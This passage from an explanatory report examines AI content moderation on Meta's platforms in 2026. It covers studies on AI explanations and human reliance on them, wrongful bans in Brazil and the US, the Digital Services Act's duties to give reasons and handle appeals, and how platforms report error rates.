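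Showing both sides also takes up space, and people who stop after the first argument get only one side. The step-by-step version averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 participants didn't scroll down to read all of it.

A newer experiment found a clear benefit from showing more than one side. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group got a single suggested law with a reason, while another got arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Everyone in these groups received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

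| Assistance | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong | Median time with right advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 87% | 46% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% | 236 seconds |

When the advice was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against were right far more often than people who saw a single suggestion, even though the arguments favoured the wrong law. The benefit was largest when the wrong law was close to the right one. When the advice was correct, people who saw the single suggestion were slightly faster. They were also slightly more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

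At these rates, the single suggestion would lead to more correct reports only if the AI were right more than about 86% of the time. The exact figure is uncertain, but the better format depends on the model's error rate, so a platform should know that rate before choosing how to present explanations. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of having nothing selected in advance. The participants were members of the public, who probably know the law less well than moderators know their platform's policy.

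Although choices improved, independent raters found no reliable difference in the quality of the reasons participants wrote for their reports, whether participants had one AI suggestion, AI arguments for and against, or no AI.

Other recent experiments also suggest that explanations alone don't help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when they saw explanations, largely when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right in 34% of the cases where the AI was wrong, both before and after they read its explanation.

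Explanations can help when they give people information they can use. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports that people recognised misinformation better with explanations based on a post's content and social context. A VLM moderator could similarly mark the relevant part of the picture and quote the rule, so the reviewer can check both without trusting the model's account of its own reasoning.

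## Mistakes, appeals and the duty to give reasons on platforms

Users whose posts or accounts are removed also need to know why so they can contest the decision, but they usually see much less than the reviewer does. Meta moved a large part of its review work from people to AI in 2026 and has since had to answer for a series of wrongful bans and restrictions. In most of these cases, it is still unclear whether a new AI model, an older classifier or a simple rule caused the mistake.

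### Meta's new systems

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to switch only where the systems consistently did better than its existing methods. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

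Meta doesn't say in its announcement whether the systems are VLMs. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes them as built on large language models. One of Meta's examples suggests that at least one of them can use images, because it identified a fake online shop partly by a real brand's logo next to unusually low prices. That system could be a VLM, or it could combine a separate logo detector with a text-only model.

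Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% of the work for some kinds of violation by the end of the year.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

Meta's main defence is that its new systems did better than people in a test. They made 13% fewer mistakes on average and found 10% more violations, according to a company statement quoted in full in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026).

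Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before deployment. But neither that page nor the statement gives the number of posts in the tests, how Meta chose them or who decided the right answers. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" means only wrong removals or also includes missed violations. If it includes both, the two figures partly measure the same thing.

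An AI system can make fewer mistakes than people overall but more on one kind of post. Suppose that people make 1,000 decisions, 900 about scams and 100 about political posts, and get 5% of each kind wrong, which is 50 mistakes. If an AI system gets 3.5% of the scams and 12% of the political posts wrong, it makes 43.5 mistakes on average. That is 13% fewer than people make, but the system is wrong about political posts more than twice as often.

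The total number of mistakes can also rise while the error rate falls. If each decision is 13% less likely to be wrong, a platform that makes over 15% more decisions will still make more mistakes. Automation makes such an increase in decisions likely, because software can check posts that no person would have had time to read.

The early results on scams also need careful interpretation. Meta reported that one system reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, says that millions of scam advertisements produced billions of impressions in the European Union and that Meta's measures against them were too weak. Meta can still contest this finding.

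### Which mistakes came from an AI model?

The table lists the main complaints about Meta's moderation in 2026, with the company's explanation of each.

| Complaint | Meta's explanation | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals that staff described | The new AI makes fewer mistakes than people | Staff blame AI systems but give no counts |
| Wrongful account bans | Older tools banned the five accounts in question | Automation of an unstated kind |
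| Restrictions on President Lula's campaign in Brazil | Technical errors | Automation of an unstated kind |
| Suspension of the No Kings coalition | Heavy traffic looked like a bot | A network security system |
| Suspension of a Florida Senate candidate's page | An error in its automated systems | Automation of an unstated kind |

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. According to Dupré's account of the interviews, some teams have half to two thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get a mistake corrected. Only the complaint about missed nuance and wrongful removals is directly about the new kind of AI. The employees can see problems that are hidden from outsiders, but a handful of anonymous interviews isn't enough to establish how common the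 mistakes are. Their complaint also contradicts Meta's claim about languages less directly than it seems, since a system can process a language and still judge posts in it badly.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells cases from a New York Times investigation in July. Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation, lost hers over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, the cases are weak evidence about the new systems, though the older tools may well include AI classifiers too.

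#### Brazil

In September, Meta disabled President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Facebook page and restricted his campaign's advertising account. Cunha (2026) reports in *Meta Blocks President Lula's Facebook Page and Campaign Ads* that Meta gave his party no justification. The campaign went to Brazil's electoral court on 10 October, accusing Meta of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Part of its evidence was an automatic translation that turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president", which was a machine error in translation rather than in moderation.

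According to Wallace, the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo found internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Meta denied unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Brazil's electoral prosecutors were not persuaded, because the errors differed between the candidates, and they said Meta hadn't fully explained how its AI tool treats content about each of them. Different errors don't prove bias, since the campaigns may have posted and advertised differently. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Without an account of what triggered each restriction, the court had little basis for a decision.

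#### The United States

No Kings is a coalition that organises protests against President Trump. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that Meta took the coalition's Instagram account offline for about 90 minutes on 17 October, during a national day of action, and that the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m. Meta first said that posting, sharing or commenting very often can trigger its automated systems. The next day it said that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been *reading* profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts, and that its security systems had mistaken this for bot traffic. Meta apologised for the error and mentioned no AI model other than Claude in its explanation.

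Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. She was holding a rally at the time. Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the page was back by the next morning. Wallace reports that Meta again blamed its automated systems.

The Oversight Board (2026), the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, responded to the Brazilian and No Kings cases on 20 October. It said Meta's safeguards should have caught the No Kings error. IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) adds that Meta had acted against Lula's advertising accounts under its fraud policies, and that the Board thought specialist reviewers should have handled it. The Board also asked why the No Kings accounts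 weren't in Cross-Check, a Meta programme that gives prominent accounts extra human review.

### What the affected user receives

Nixon received a notice that her account, "or activity on it", broke the rules on account integrity. The notice didn't specify any post or activity. She had 180 days to appeal, until 25 April 2027, but she would have had to guess what to argue about. The No Kings organisers would have had the same problem. They could have defended their posting habits on the first evening, but the next day they would have learned that the decision had nothing to do with posting.

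Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta told her that it would permanently delete her information and that she couldn't ask for another review. Constantin describes that appeal as automated, but Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both could be true if Meta counts only some appeals as reaching a final decision, or if its practice differs from its policy, but a user can't tell from the outside.

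Other users report the same obstacles. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes Oversight Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that people with disabled accounts often can't appeal, or find the process "opaque, impractical or unavailable". According to the LatAm Journalism Review, the nonprofit CTRL+Z has counted 154 complaints since 2025, 57 of them in 2026, from journalists and news outlets about suspended or blocked accounts. Several complainants said they could not reach a person at the company. The count is preliminary, and some of the suspensions may have been justified.

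### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users in the EU, such as Hanson, stronger rights than Nixon or Lula had. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 17 requires a platform to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a user's post, payments or account. The platform must give the facts behind the decision, the rule or law it relied on, and why the content breaks it. It must also disclose any use of automated means and explain how to contest the decision. The whole statement must be precise enough for the user to do so effectively.

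Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and the platform has to answer with reasons. The Act lets a platform use a VLM to remove a post without human involvement, but qualified staff have to supervise the decision on a complaint, which can't be fully automated. If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, Meta broke this rule. A user who loses can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, although that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

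Under Article 15, platforms must publish regular reports that describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Researchers could use these figures to check what Meta's employees said about languages other than English, but only for official EU languages.

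Article 24 also requires platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. Outsiders can use it to count which rules a platform cites and how often it reports using automation. They can't check whether a reason fits the post, because the entry doesn't include the post. They also can't tell from a label such as "fully automated" whether the platform used a VLM or a program that detects copies of known images.

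#### Enforcement against Meta

In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals process broke the Act, because users couldn't explain their objections or attach evidence. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that Meta denied breaking the law. Commission officials told heise online that they had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms, and that people had trouble appealing when Meta blocked a Facebook page.

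Meta later offered changes, which the European Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta has four months to introduce them. Users who appeal will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users will also be able to report illegal content in two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 they need now.

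A text box for appeals can supply information that moderation models lack. The nursing teacher who posted a photograph of an open wound could write that it belongs to a lesson and attach the lesson plan. Without the box, whoever decides the appeal sees the same photograph and caption as before, and has little reason to reach a different verdict. The commitments don't oblige Meta to give better reasons for its original decisions, so users may still have to fill in the box without knowing what they did wrong.

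### Could a generated explanation meet these duties?

A VLM could write a statement of reasons for every post it removes, but it could supply only some of what Article 17 requires.

| Required content | Could a VLM supply it? |
|---|---|
| What the platform restricted, and where relevant for how long and in which countries | No, this has to come from the platform's records |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | In part, but it may name facts that had no influence |
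| Any use of automated means | No, this also has to come from the records |
| The rule, and why the content breaks it | Yes, if the model applies the rule correctly |
| How to contest the decision | A standard text is enough |

The requirements in the second and fourth rows differ. A platform can explain why a photograph breaks a rule by pointing to the exposed tissue and quoting the ban on it. That explanation can be correct even if the model actually reacted to the amount of red in the picture, but it would be false as an account of the facts the platform relied on. Faithfulness therefore seems to matter legally for at least one part of the statement.

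The platform makes the decision, and the model is only one of its tools. If a reviewer reads the model's explanation, checks it against the picture and removes the photograph for that reason, the stated reason can reasonably be treated as the platform's real one, whatever happened inside the model. If the model's verdict takes effect without a person checking it, the stated reason is the real one only if it describes what produced the verdict.

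An unfaithful explanation does most harm when software also decides the appeal. The nursing teacher reads that her photograph shows exposed tissue, and answers that the policy allows this in medical teaching. If the same model judges her appeal and is still reacting to the red color in the photograph, her argument will not change the decision. A person reviewing the post afresh could accept her argument. Article 20's requirement of human involvement partly makes up for explanations that nobody can verify.

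How much human review makes up for depends on what the reviewer does. A reviewer who confirms the model's verdict and reason in a few seconds might satisfy the wording of the Act. In the German experiment on reporting illegal posts, a single wrong suggestion misled people much more often than arguments for and against several laws did. The experiment tested initial reports, not appeals, but it is a good reason to show appeal reviewers the user's objection beside the model's explanation, or to let them judge the post before they see either.

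Many verdicts also come from systems that produce no explanation. TikTok's cascade, for example, ends in a one-word answer. A platform could ask a VLM to explain such a verdict afterwards, but the explanation would be a guess about another system's reasons. In the case of the No Kings account, a VLM that looked through the coalition's posts might have written a fluent paragraph blaming protest content, when according to Meta the cause was a pattern of network requests. For cases like that, a record of which rule fired and at what threshold would be shorter and more useful than generated text.

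### Error rates that depend on complaints

Article 15 doesn't define the error rate, so a platform could publish a misleadingly low one by counting only the mistakes that users get reversed. Suppose software removes a million posts and 91% of the removals are correct, in line with Meta's figure for Facebook. The other 90,000 are mistakes. If users appeal one in ten of those mistakes and win every time, the platform reverses 9,000 decisions and could report an error rate of 0.9% instead of 9%.

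This measure also improves when appealing gets harder. If a confusing form halved the number of appeals, the reported rate would drop to 0.45% with no change in the software. Meta avoids this problem by having people review a random sample of removed posts to measure its precision. Users still can't judge the new AI systems' reliability from an overall figure, because it also includes decisions by older tools and people. Publishing the same figure and the missed violations for each kind of system would resolve most of the questions about the 13% claim.

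### The arguments over automation

Meta's case for automation is stronger than its recent mistakes suggest. The company argues that AI works faster than people, applies rules more consistently across billions of posts, and spares reviewers from repeatedly viewing graphic material. People also make mistakes and can't review everything. Bluesky's moderators, for example, usually see a post only after someone reports it.

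Civil-society groups no longer oppose automation as such. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (July 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, York and McSherry accept that automation will remain and argue that accountability has to keep pace. They open with leaked documents about mistakes by Meta's software for detecting terrorist content. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, is more worried about elections. Wallace quotes its October report, which calls reliance on automated and crowdsourced systems during a fast-moving campaign "an untested proposition" and says that platforms have disclosed little about how they test these systems.

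These positions are partly compatible. A platform can let software make most first decisions and still publish its test methods, tell users what triggered a restriction and have people decide the appeals. The positions differ mainly on how many human reviewers are needed and which users should have access to them. In Brazil, Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Cross-Check offers something similar to other prominent accounts. A teacher with a small business gets neither, though she may lose most of her income if she is wrongly banned.

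Human review of appeals about single posts may be less expensive than it sounds. If each appeal took 18 seconds, the time Snapchat's moderators needed for a text post, a million appeals would take 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people. Pictures, videos and written objections would take longer. Appeals about whole accounts would take longer still, because the reviewer may have to read years of posts and, in a case like Rodney's, work out whether the owner or a hacker published them.
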